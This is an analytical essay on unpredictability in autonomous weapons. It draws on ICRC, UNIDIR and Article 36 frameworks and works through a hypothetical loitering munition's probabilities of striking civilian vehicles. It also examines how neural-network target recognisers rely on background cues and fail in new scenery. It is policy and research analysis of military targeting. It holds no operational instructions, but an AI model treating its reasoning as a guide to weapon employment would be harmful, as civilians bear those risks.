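# Kinds of Unpredictability in Autonomous Weapons, and Which Ones Machine Learning Adds

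## What it means for an autonomous weapon to be unpredictable

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition includes old weapons such as landmines, as well as air-defence guns that fire on incoming missiles, missiles that home on radar transmitters, and small aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors find a target. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Predictability is central to those talks because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do will find it hard to obey the law that protects civilians in war.

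"Unpredictable" can mean different things. A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, and an engineer who trains an image-recognition program does not know exactly what the program has learned to look for. Both could fairly call the result unpredictable, but the soldier lacks knowledge about the road and the engineer about the machine, so a measure that helps with one problem may not help with the other. *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a study on the subject by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said it was still unclear what "predictable" means when applied to an intelligent system. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the study, proposed one way of sorting the meanings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed a different but overlapping one the year before.

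### Which weapons count

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's wording, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes as an exemplar of the standard view. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch hold much the same view. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and a purely mechanical device can qualify. A weapon with a human supervisor who can override it also qualifies if it could continue without that person. The UN's group of governmental experts has since agreed on its own definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

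A narrower definition would make learning during use part of what "autonomous" means. Lundgren and Wood reject this definition because a system that rewrote its own program during use almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces must carry out before they field a weapon. Every autonomous weapon would then count as unpredictable before anyone had examined one. Under the standard definition, some autonomous weapons learn but most so far have not, so we can still ask what difference learning makes.

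All autonomous weapons have a target profile, the generalised sensor pattern that triggers a strike. For an anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight on a plate. For a weapon that hunts radars, it is a type of radio emission, and for some air-defence systems it is an object moving within a certain range of speeds along a certain kind of path. A profile describes a category, never an individual. The person who activates the weapon chooses the profile, the place and the period, or accepts the designers' choices. The weapon then targets whatever fits the profile in that place during that period.

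In 2019 most autonomous weapons used simple software to match target profiles. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes them as generally running on rules that programmers wrote. It cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Nearly all of the autonomous weapons then in use attacked objects or vehicles under real-time human supervision. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says the fixed and relatively simple profiles of this older design make it more likely that an operator will understand what might set the weapon off.

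That picture probably fits existing weapons as a whole better than the newest ones. Bode and Watts (2023) point to loitering munitions, expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target with their sensors, then fly into it and explode. Armed forces have used them in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and some designs combine automated, autonomous and AI technologies.

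### Written rules and learned ones

In rule-based software, a programmer states the condition for each action. For example, a weapon might fire if an incoming object's speed is within a set range and its path leads to the ship. Someone with access to the code can read this condition, and it doesn't change after the software is designed.

In machine learning, a program builds its own model from a large number of examples instead of following a written condition. To make a tank recogniser, developers might collect many thousands of aerial pictures, label each one "tank" or "not a tank", and run them through a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. The network's answers are worthless at first. During training, a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of pictures, in the direction that would have brought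 the answers closer to the labels. The developers stop training when they judge the answers good enough. If the parameters then stay fixed in use, the network is called frozen.

The ICRC calls this arrangement off-line learning and reported it as the usual one in civilian products in 2019, because systems that go on learning after release make more errors. Online learning, the alternative, changes the model as new data come in, so that a weapon of that sort might no longer be the weapon that the testers examined. A frozen network avoids this particular trouble. It leaves another one in place. Nobody wrote the condition under which the network answers "tank", and as a rule nobody can read it off the parameters either. The developers chose the examples and the procedure. What the network took from the examples they can only find out by trying it, and for that reason the ICRC rates the outputs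 of learning systems as much less predictable than those of systems that run on written rules. (A frozen network can be entirely deterministic, giving the same answer to the same picture every time, and still surprise its makers.)

### Reliability, process and outcome

The ICRC distinguishes predictability from reliability, which is a measure of how often a system fails. Predictability is knowledge of how the system will function in a given set of circumstances, including the effects that will follow. In the ICRC's narrow sense, a weapon is predictable if people know the process by which it carries out its task, and in its broad sense, if they know the outcome of activating it. Handier names for these are "process predictability" and "outcome predictability".

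An anti-personnel mine may be highly reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it. Its process is also about as predictable as a process can be, since anything over the set weight triggers it. But its outcome is highly unpredictable, because nobody knows who or what will set it off, or when. In most places where armed forces laid such mines, the effects were indiscriminate, and a better fuze would not have changed that. A treaty banned the mines in 1997. The ICRC makes the same point about a loitering weapon that attacks radars. The weapon may always detect the right type of signal and never attack anything else, but its user still does not know which radar it will hit, where that radar will be, or whether civilians will be near it.

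The ICRC concludes from these cases that all autonomous weapons have unpredictable outcomes to some degree, because their surroundings trigger them. It adds that complex control software, especially machine learning, may add unpredictability of process.

This distinction is a good first step, and it rules out two common mistakes. One is blaming artificial intelligence for an uncertainty that every minefield has, and the other is assuming that machine learning adds nothing because that uncertainty is old. But the line is not sharp, since the ICRC acknowledges that rule-based software also becomes less predictable as it grows more complicated, for instance when it combines readings from several sensors. A pressure plate is at one end of the scale and a large neural network is at the other, with much ordinary military software in between.

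An unreliable weapon can still be predictable. A hypothetical infrared seeker that finds vehicles by their warmth might miss half of them around dawn and dusk, when the vehicles and the ground are at nearly the same temperature, and work well at other hours. The seeker is unreliable over a whole day, but its failures are easy to foresee, and a commander can avoid them by launching at noon.

Suppose an image recogniser gives the right answer in 999 of every 1,000 test pictures, and the pictures it gets wrong have nothing in common that anyone can find. One shows a bus, another a shed roof, and a third an empty stretch of road. This recogniser is far more reliable than the infrared seeker, but its user can't prevent failures by avoiding a certain time of day or kind of object. The user knows that it will fail at some point, but not what it will fail on. UNIDIR (2021), summarising its report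 *Known Unknowns*, describes autonomous systems as liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Improving the recogniser's test score makes such failures rarer but does not by itself make them easier to predict.

### An example munition

A specific example makes the remaining distinctions easier to keep separate. The weapon described below is hypothetical, and all the figures are invented.

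The example is a loitering munition with one warhead. Its operator launches it into a box of 20 square kilometres, where it may search for 30 minutes. The box contains 4 enemy tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. When the munition examines a vehicle, it has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a tank and a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for one. The second figure is its false-match rate, the share of non-targets that it mistakes for targets. The munition attacks the first object that matches its target profile, which uses up its only warhead.

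A time limit is realistic, though this particular length may not be. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* notes that a loitering munition is limited by its flight time, whereas a mine can stay in place for a very long time. The false-match rate looks small, but how much it matters depends on what the munition flies over. If it examined all 200 civilian vehicles without attacking, it would on average mistake one of them for a tank.

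None of these figures depends on the kind of software in the munition. Written rules and a frozen network could both have a recognition rate of 0.9 and a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent. But an engineer might be able to say much more about which civilian vehicles are at risk, and why, with one than with the other.

### Holland Michel's three kinds

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) distinguishes three meanings of predictability for a military AI system.

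Technical predictability is the extent to which a system performs in use as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. The example munition is technically predictable to the extent that its recognition rate of 0.9 and false-match rate of 0.5 per cent on the test range also hold in the box. Suppose the testers measured these rates correctly over dry fields in summer, but the operator launches over snow. The recognition rate might drop to 0.6, or the false-match rate might climb to 2 per cent. In the second case, an average of four civilian vehicles in 200 would match, while anyone relying on the test figures would expect one.

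Operational predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions. Even if the test figures hold exactly, the operator cannot predict which way the munition will turn at the end of its first pass, which vehicle it will examine first, or which it will dive on. He would need to know where all 204 vehicles are, but a weapon that searches is more useful when he doesn't know where the tanks are.

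The third kind concerns the effects of using the system. The munition may recognise a real tank and strike it, as its designers intended, and the operator may even have guessed which tank it would be. But if he didn't know that the crew had parked beside a house with a family in the cellar, he would not have predicted the effect of the strike. This could happen without any change to the munition's software.

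*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the study as finding that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. How well operators can anticipate a system depends on factors outside it, including the environment and the operators' own capacity to understand the system, so the same weapon may be more predictable to one person than to another. The ICRC lists similar factors: the environment, how the system interacts with it, and the complexity of the task. It uses civil aviation as a comparison. An aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because the sky contains far fewer objects than a street.

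Because the surroundings matter so much, limits on use can make a weapon somewhat more predictable without any change to its software. The ICRC mentions limits on the environment, the area and the time. If the example munition's area were cut from 20 square kilometres to 2, over ground with no roads, its operator would know much more about what it would hit, but no more about how it distinguishes a tank from a truck.

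### Where the two schemes part

Holland Michel's three kinds of predictability only partly work as subdivisions of the ICRC's two. Operational predictability and the predictability of effects both fit within the ICRC's broad sense, which covers how a weapon will function in given circumstances and what effects it will have. But the ICRC's terms alone don't distinguish between not knowing which tank the munition will strike and not knowing who is standing next to it.

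The ICRC's narrow sense of predictability differs from technical predictability, although both seem to be about the machine and not the battlefield. The narrow sense refers to whether people know the process by which the weapon works. Technical predictability is about whether the weapon keeps performing as it did in tests, so a weapon can have either without the other.

Suppose a radar-hunting weapon follows one written rule, which all its engineers know: attack any transmitter on a certain band with a certain pulse pattern. On the test range, where the only such transmitters are military, the weapon never makes a mistake. Its user then sends it to a coast where a harbour authority has bought a radar with the same pulse pattern, and the weapon attacks it. The weapon is predictable in the ICRC's narrow sense, because it followed the process everyone knew, but not in Holland Michel's technical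 sense, because its performance was far from the test result.

In the reverse case, technical predictability is good but process predictability is poor. An example is the munition with a frozen network, used over the same fields where its testers flew it. Nobody can state the rule it uses to recognise a tank, but it has recognised nine in ten over hundreds of flights and continues to do so.

In familiar conditions, a commander should prefer the weapon with the steady record, because a long run of similar flights is a better guide to how much harm to expect than a readable rule. In new conditions, he should prefer the weapon whose rule is known, because its engineers can work out what the rule will do in a case nobody has tested. If someone had mentioned the harbour radar to the engineers of the first weapon, they could have predicted the mistake without a test. If the engineers of the second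 weapon learn that it will fly over snow, they can only guess how it will behave or test it there. New conditions are common in war, and some arise because an enemy has deliberately sought them out.

The narrow sense is also ambiguous, because "knowing the process" can mean knowing the mechanism or knowing the rule that connects cause and result. When the ICRC calls the mine's process predictable, it cites the rule (enough weight, then detonation) rather than describing the springs and the striker. The distinction hardly matters for a mine, because anyone who understands the fuze knows the rule. It matters a great deal for a neural network, because an engineer can have every parameter on file and be able to repeat every step of the calculation, yet still be unable to say what sorts of object the network will classify as "tank". For weapons, the useful meaning is knowing the rule, since that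 would let somebody foresee a strike.

Both schemes classify what a person fails to foresee, but neither sorts the failures by cause. The cause determines whether machine learning has added anything and whether a given remedy will work. The table lists five causes. Machine learning may aggravate the last, although that cause does not depend on it. Spazian and colleagues report that hidden interactions, within one system or between several, can produce feedback loops and other unintended effects, and that these may be more likely where the systems rely on machine learning.

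| Source of unpredictability | What people cannot fully foresee | Does it require machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Who or what will match the target profile, and where and when | No; a landmine has it |
| Learned perception | Which objects a trained recogniser will take for targets, especially in conditions unlike its training data | Yes |
| Learned control | Which actions a trained controller will take to reach the goal its developers set | Yes |
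| Retraining | How behaviour will change when the system learns again, between versions or during use | Yes, though an ordinary software update can also change behaviour |
| Interaction | What several systems will do together that none of them does alone | No, though learning may make it likelier |

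## Not knowing when, where and whom the weapon will strike

The operator of the example munition knows what it is searching for, where it may search and for how long, but not which vehicle it will dive on. Similarly, anyone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly when, where and whom it will strike, because the surroundings trigger the weapon. This is called situational uncertainty.

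The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) describes users who "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike. Nor will they know exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect. By definition, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the individual target, but whether the user knows it depends on the surroundings. Someone who lays a naval mine in a channel that only one warship uses can be fairly sure which ship will set it off, even though they haven't aimed at that ship. Users can therefore reduce some of this uncertainty by studying or controlling the surroundings, but choosing the individual target would require a different kind of weapon.

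### From activation to strike

In *Target Profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, described all such weapons as using a single process. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the analysis meets certain conditions, called the target profile. The process runs within an "envelope" of time and space without human involvement.

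After a person activates the weapon, it searches or waits. Its sensor takes a few measurements of something nearby, such as the weight, heat, shape or radio emission of a vehicle or person. The software or mechanism compares those measurements with the target profile, and the weapon strikes if they match.

When the user activates the weapon, he knows the target profile, the boundaries and the time limit. Once the search begins, what happens next depends on who and what is in the area, which he can't learn from any knowledge of the weapon. He has therefore lost track before the weapon compares anything with the profile, the step where any computing happens. A match determines whom or what the weapon will strike, where and when. The user learns this just before the strike if he is watching, and otherwise afterwards, if at all.

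The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) contrasts attack orders for aimed or remote-controlled weapons with those for autonomous weapons. In the first case, the user chooses a specific armoured vehicle, "at the corner of that street", to attack now. In the second, the user specifies armoured vehicles that fit a technical signature, somewhere within several square kilometres, at some point in the next minutes or hours.

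Things that nobody meant to attack can also match the target profile, because the weapon attacks the source of a certain pattern of sensor data, as Article 36 puts it. If the profile is the heat of vehicle engines in general, a delivery van fits it as well as an armoured car does. Because the profile only approximates what its designers intended, the weapon is more likely to attack something else the longer it is active and the more things it encounters. Designers can narrow the profile, but the weapon may then miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from it.

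### A mine, a naval gun and a radar hunter

For a landmine, activation means laying and arming it. The mine doesn't search for targets, and its target profile is a minimum weight. Article 36 uses illustrative thresholds of 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kilograms for an anti-vehicle mine. A schoolchild or a goat exceeds the first threshold, just as a soldier does, and a bus exceeds the second. The soldier who laid the mine knows where it will strike, if someone has kept the map, but not when or whom.

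Close-in naval guns, such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper, leave a much smaller gap. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, a radar detects an incoming missile or aircraft, and a computer estimates its path, aims the gun and fires. Some weapons of this family have been in use since the 1980s, and at least 30 states had them by the time of the meeting. When a ship's crew switches the gun to automatic, they don't know which missile will come, from which direction or when. But they know that any engagement will take place close to the ship, that few harmless things fly at a warship in that way, and that they can switch the gun off.

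Users still can't always know what an autonomous weapon will strike. One speaker at the meeting said that Iron Dome, an Israeli land-based system that fires interceptor missiles at rockets and shells, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. Operators of the land-based version of Phalanx reduce this danger by constantly updating its computer with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which it uses to calculate where it may fire. These updates give the system better information about that day's air traffic, but they don't change how it recognises a rocket.

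The user of a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, does not know exactly when, where or what it will strike. The ICRC says it searches a designated area for a designated period and attacks radars whose emissions match signatures that people stored in it beforehand. The timing depends partly on the enemy, since a radar that is switched off emits nothing for the Harpy to match.

None of these weapons needs machine learning; a spring, a calculated flight path or a stored signature is enough. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains more generally that the consequences of rule-based software's output depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack, which the user does not know when activating the weapon.

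### The odds for one munition

The example munition gives a rough measure of this ignorance. Its box holds 4 enemy tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, its recognition rate is 0.9, and its false-match rate is 0.005. The measure assumes that the munition examines each vehicle once, in random order, until one matches, and that the results are independent.

The chance that a given civilian vehicle does *not* match is 0.995. The chance that none of the 200 would match is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.37. So the chance that the box contains at least one civilian vehicle that the munition would take for a tank is

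1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63.

With an error rate of 0.5 per cent per vehicle, the chance of at least one error among 200 civilian vehicles is 63 per cent. In half the area, with 100 civilian vehicles, the chance is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent.

The chance of a wrong strike also depends on whether the munition meets a tank first, because it has only one warhead. Suppose that all four tanks and one civilian car would match. Any of these five objects could trigger the strike, and the car comes first one time in five. With two such cars, a civilian vehicle comes first two times in six. In general, if T tanks and C civilian vehicles would match, the chance that a civilian vehicle comes first is C/(C + T). Averaging this over the possible values of C and T, each weighted by its probability, gives about a 19 per cent chance of a wrong strike. In the remaining 81 per cent of cases the munition hits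 one of the four tanks, each equally likely.

The time of the strike is equally uncertain. If the munition inspects the vehicles at a steady pace and would need the full 30 minutes to inspect them all, it has an even chance of striking within about four and a half minutes, and roughly a 1 in 18 chance of still searching after 15 minutes.

The assumption that false matches are independent is convenient but often wrong. Suppose that the 200 vehicles came in 20 groups of ten identical vehicles, and that either all the vehicles in a group matched or none did. The average number of false matches would still be one. But the chance of having any would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, and if there were any, there would be at least ten.

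The operator in this example knows every probability exactly, which no real operator does, since the false-match rate is uncertain in a new place. He still can't say which vehicle the weapon will hit. Even if the false-match rate were zero, he wouldn't know which of the four tanks it would hit, and each tank has different neighbours.

### What limits on use can do

Limits on use reduce situational uncertainty because fewer things in the surroundings can trigger a strike. Boulanin and colleagues class limits on target type, area and duration as controls on the weapon's parameters of use, and keeping civilians out as a control on the environment. The table shows how some of these limits would work for the example munition, and what happens if the operator's information is wrong.

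| What is in the search area | Chance that at least one civilian vehicle would match | Chance that the munition strikes a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tanks, 200 civilian vehicles | 63% | 19% |
| Half the area: 2 tanks, 100 civilian vehicles | 39% | 16% |
| Half the area, well chosen: 4 tanks, 100 civilian vehicles | 39% | 10% |
| The tanks have left: 200 civilian vehicles | 63% | 63% |
| 4 tanks, no civilian vehicles | 0% | 0% |

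If halving the area removes tanks and cars in the same proportion, the risk to civilians falls only from 19 per cent to 16, because the mix of vehicles is unchanged. The risk falls much further if the operator knows enough to draw the smaller box around the tanks. An area limit helps mostly by letting people find out more about a smaller piece of ground, and they lose most of the benefit if they don't do so.

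The most worrying case is when the tanks have left. The munition then has no legitimate target to find, so it keeps examining civilian vehicles until one matches its target profile or its time runs out. Article 36 notes that for a weapon with a single strike, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on the number of civilian vehicles around it. That chance depends at least as much on whether any military vehicles are present.

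A time limit reduces the risk to civilians most when the tanks have gone. Stopping the search after 15 minutes then cuts the risk from 63 per cent to 39. If the tanks are present, it barely changes the risk (18 per cent instead of 19), since the munition has usually struck something by then. A time limit also reduces a risk that the calculation leaves out. Vehicles drive in and out and people come home, so a count made before launch becomes less accurate by the minute. The ICRC's 2025 paper argues that such changes become more likely and larger as the area and duration grow, and that they are a particular danger in and near cities.

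Limits on target type work differently, because their effect depends on how many civilian objects fit the target profile. The same paper compares a weapon that looks for the signature of a type of enemy submarine with one that looks for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but fleeing civilians in similar trucks could easily trigger the second. Suppose the example munition were looking for 4 such trucks, and 20 of the 200 civilian vehicles were the same model. It could not tell the 24 trucks apart, so the odds would be at least five to one that it struck a civilian. A better recogniser would not help, because the munition would already be recognising the trucks correctly, and the problem would be that the profile also fits civilian trucks. This is one reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that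 are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

It also calls for limits on the number of strikes. With one warhead, the munition can hit at most one wrong vehicle. If it had enough warheads to attack everything that matched, it would hit an average of one civilian vehicle per full search, and sometimes three or four.

Human supervision lets somebody act on the facts once they emerge, provided there is time between the weapon matching a target and firing. It does not help predict the target in advance, since a crew member supervising a naval gun knows no more than anyone else about the next target when the gun is switched on.

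### Shells, missiles and the aim point

An artillery officer might object that this uncertainty is not special to autonomous weapons, because all war involves killing people whom nobody has individually identified. Gun crews rarely see the people they fire at. Someone may walk into the target area before a shell lands, and a long-range missile leaves much more time for that to happen. The report that placed the enemy there may also have been wrong.

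Much of this is true, and Article 36 grants that intelligence can be faulty and that shells can miss. It replies that a gunner applies force to a "where and when", while the user of an autonomous weapon applies it to a "what". A gunner who has picked a crossroads and a minute may not know who will be there, but he has only one place and time to check. He can send a drone over the crossroads, or hold his fire until a market there closes. The munition's operator would have to do the same for 20 square kilometres over half an hour. Boulanin and colleagues call the difference fundamental, while accepting that aimed weapons leave some unpredictability too.

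The reply is right about what the user chooses, but it doesn't show that users of autonomous weapons always know less than users of other weapons. A crew that shells a crossroads at night based on yesterday's report may know far less about whom they will kill than a ship's crew running Phalanx. How much a user knows depends on the place and the preparation as well as the type of weapon.

Some weapons fall between the two. The ICRC's 2016 report describes missiles that fly to a designated location and only then switch on a sensor to determine their target. Some people class these as semi-autonomous because a person has sent them to a specific area. A user who sends one to an area hardly bigger than the only ship in it has more or less aimed at that ship, but sending one into a busy strait is much closer to launching a Harpy. The objection therefore becomes weaker as the search area grows.

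A sensor-triggered weapon is also worse than a shell when its user is badly informed. A shell that landed at a random point in the munition's box would almost certainly hit open ground, since 204 vehicles cover very little of 20 square kilometres. The munition keeps searching until it finds an object, so a mistaken strike nearly always hits something.

### Better recognisers in busier places

These calculations would also hold for a munition that ran on hand-written rules. Machine learning can still increase situational uncertainty indirectly, by changing where armed forces think they can use such weapons.

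Armed forces have so far kept most autonomous weapons in places where little can go wrong. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, they are still mostly used under supervision against military objects, usually where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and many are fixed in place. Mines are the main exception. Part of the reason is probably technical. Simple rules suit targets with a distinctive signature, such as a radar emitting pulses or an object flying fast towards a ship. It is much harder to write rules that pick out a tank on a road full of lorries, from any angle and in any light, whereas machine learning is good at image recognition.

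If a weapon's recogniser can handle the road, people may be tempted to use the weapon there. The same ICRC paper warns that current military trends, including a broadening of target types and situations and the rapid integration of AI into targeting, could erode the existing limits. Article 36 describes a similar temptation with software that holds fire when it detects a protected object such as an ambulance. The software might make each attack a little safer, but commanders might then accept more attacks, and attacks in places they know less about.

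The example munition shows how this could happen. Suppose a new recogniser halves the false-match rate to 0.25 per cent, and the munition's owners now feel able to use it near a town, in a box with 1,000 civilian vehicles and the same 4 tanks. The chance that at least one civilian vehicle matches rises from 63 per cent to 92 per cent, and the chance that the munition strikes one roughly doubles, from 19 per cent to 37 per cent. The user therefore knows less about whom the munition will hit, even though its software has improved.

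So far this is a warning about a trend, and none of these documents measures how far better recognition has changed where armed forces use such weapons. Speakers at the ICRC's 2016 meeting mentioned another pressure besides machine learning, the wish to operate where an enemy jams communications, which would lead to less supervision whatever software the weapons carried. The owners of the new recogniser could also have kept the munition in the original box, where the chance of striking a civilian vehicle would have fallen from 19 per cent to about 10 per cent.

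## Why a fixed neural network can be deterministic and still hard to foresee

The calculations for the example munition assumed that its false-match rate was known. If its recogniser is a neural network, testers measured that rate on a particular set of images, and the rate may be quite different over the ground where the munition flies. Unlike situational uncertainty, which is about the traffic below, this uncertainty is about the weapon itself, and it exists even when the network is fixed.

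### From pixels to a match

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition by radar, divides the task into two stages. Detection finds the places in a large image where a target might be, and classification identifies what is at each one. A munition with a camera can work the same way.

Suppose the detection software has cut out a square of 128 by 128 pixels around a vehicle. The computer represents this square as a list of 16,384 numbers, each between 0 for black and 255 for white. The network's first layer takes a small patch of pixels, multiplies each one by a parameter and adds up the results, then repeats this across the whole square. It does this with many sets of parameters, one of which might give a large total wherever a dark area borders a light one. After a simple step such as setting negative totals to zero, the next layer combines the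 totals in much the same way. Many layers later, the network produces a score for "tank", say between 0 and 1. If the designers have set the threshold at 0.8, the munition treats a score of 0.83 as a match and dives, but at 0.79 it flies on to the next vehicle.

The designers control the threshold, and raising it gives fewer false matches but more missed tanks. They did not choose the network's parameters, which can number in the millions. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained networks with between 3.2 million and 43.7 million parameters each to find drones in thermal images (*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*). Together, a network's parameters form a rule that divides all possible pictures into matches and non-matches, but nobody ever wrote that rule down in terms of vehicles.

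### The same picture gives the same answer

Nothing in this calculation is random. The same 16,384 numbers produce the same score every time, apart from possible small rounding differences. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. It rounds 1.00 + 0.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. But if it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

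Language models use the same kind of arithmetic as target recognisers. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs of a language model on one device typically agree, but two designs of graphics processor may add numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the result. *DiFR* (2025) reports identical results when the model, software and device stay the same and the software adds in a fixed order. In a target recogniser, such small differences should matter only when a score falls almost exactly on the threshold, and a manufacturer can largely remove them by keeping the processor and software the same.

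So a frozen network can be deterministic for practical purposes, but that does not make it predictable, because the only general way to find out what it will do with a picture is to run it on that picture. The munition's operator has no pictures of the 204 vehicles in the box as they will look from the air in twenty minutes. A vehicle also does not produce the same picture twice, because its shadow moves, its engine cools and the camera passes at a different height.

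People plan with descriptions such as "bus at dusk". An engineer can apply a written rule to that description, but can't work out a network's score from it. The engineer can instead test the network on pictures of buses at dusk and count the matches. Even a very good test doesn't show what the network will do with a kind of bus that wasn't in the pictures.

Nobody can test a neural network on every possible image. A square of 16,384 pixels with 256 possible values each can hold 256^16,384 different pictures, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera would record, but nobody has a list of the rest. The ICRC says of autonomous systems in general that testers cannot try every input, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have seen.

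A fixed neural network is deterministic software, or very nearly, but some official writing confuses determinism with predictability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who work for the US Department of Defense, contrasts the unpredictability of neural networks with "deterministic software". It also objects that nobody can test a network exhaustively, which is true of most ordinary programs as well. Its better point is that nobody can easily reason about whether a network is correct.

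### Learning the ground along with the vehicle

Training adjusts the parameters to use whatever patterns in the examples help separate the labels, whether those patterns come from the tanks themselves or from their surroundings. If every tank in the training set stood on mud and every lorry on asphalt, mud would be a useful clue. A network that relied on it would do well in any test drawn from the same pictures, but over farmland it might mistake a tractor on muddy ground for a tank.

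A neural network can often identify a vehicle in a radar image from the surrounding ground alone. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes it collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR recognition methods on MSTAR, a public set of American radar images of ten military vehicles, and recent networks score about 99 per cent. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

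Shaya repeated the experiment on a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, where guessing would score 2.5 per cent. The network scored 63.3 per cent without being shown a vehicle. Another network, given only the position of the blacked-out square, scored 5.2 per cent, so the position revealed very little about the vehicle type.

These networks had only the ground to learn from, so their scores show that the ground contained much of the answer, but not that a network shown the whole image would use it. Shaya also cites an older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, who used a network already trained on complete MSTAR images. Removing the ground cut its accuracy from 98 per cent to 33, while hiding the vehicle cut it to 27. Some of this loss of accuracy may have occurred because the network had never been trained on partly blank images.

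The most convincing evidence that networks rely on the background comes from testing them in new scenery. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in a city, a factory site and a wood. Networks that saw whole images got 22.8 per cent right, while those trained and tested on the vehicle alone, with the ground blacked out, got 30.8 per cent. If the networks had been ignoring the ground, removing it should not have helped. The study is a single-author preprint with three training runs per condition, but the gain appeared in all three new scenes.

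Researchers had noticed the problem with MSTAR by 2004. The usual test could not reveal it, because the test images had the same ground as the training images, so a recogniser that used the ground scored just as well as one that did not. The problem was easy to find once somebody thought of covering up the vehicle, but it is hard to think of the right thing to cover up. Lenhard and colleagues suggest that a network could also pick up clues from the timestamps and aiming marks that many thermal cameras print onto their pictures. Someone looking at the pictures can at least see those marks, whereas a faint texture that varies with the vehicle type would be much harder to suspect.

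Sometimes we can see a mistake but not its cause. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales presentation in which an executive boasted that a targeting algorithm could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same demonstration, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. An incidental cue may or may not have caused the error. An observer would struggle to say what the tree and the person had in common, and so would have struggled to predict the mistake.

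### New ground, new angles, new camouflage

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It can cause errors when a cue is misleading, but also when the vehicle itself looks different from a steeper angle or a tree hides half of it.

In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of several shifts separately. They flew a drone-mounted radar over the 40 types of civilian vehicle that Shaya later used, in five kinds of scenery, and tested ten recognition methods. The table shows their results for ConvNeXt, a widely used image network.

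| What differed between training and test images | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (a random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 88.4% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 24,361 | 83.1% |
| Steepness of view: trained at 15 degrees, tested at 30, 45 and 60 | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Compass direction of the view | 18,636 | 21.1% |
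| Scenery: trained on open ground, tested among buildings and trees | 19,584 | 16.5% |

The best of the ten methods scored only 33.6 per cent in new scenery. Part of the drop is due to the smaller training sets used for the networks in the lower rows, not to the shift. But this cannot explain most of it, because a network with 24,361 training images still scored 83.1 per cent when only the polarisation changed. Shaya's scenery test used one training set throughout, so training set size cannot explain its drop from 96.8 per cent on unseen images from the training scenes to 22.8 per cent on the new scenes.

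The 96 per cent at the top is probably a little too high. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, as Shaya points out, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set.

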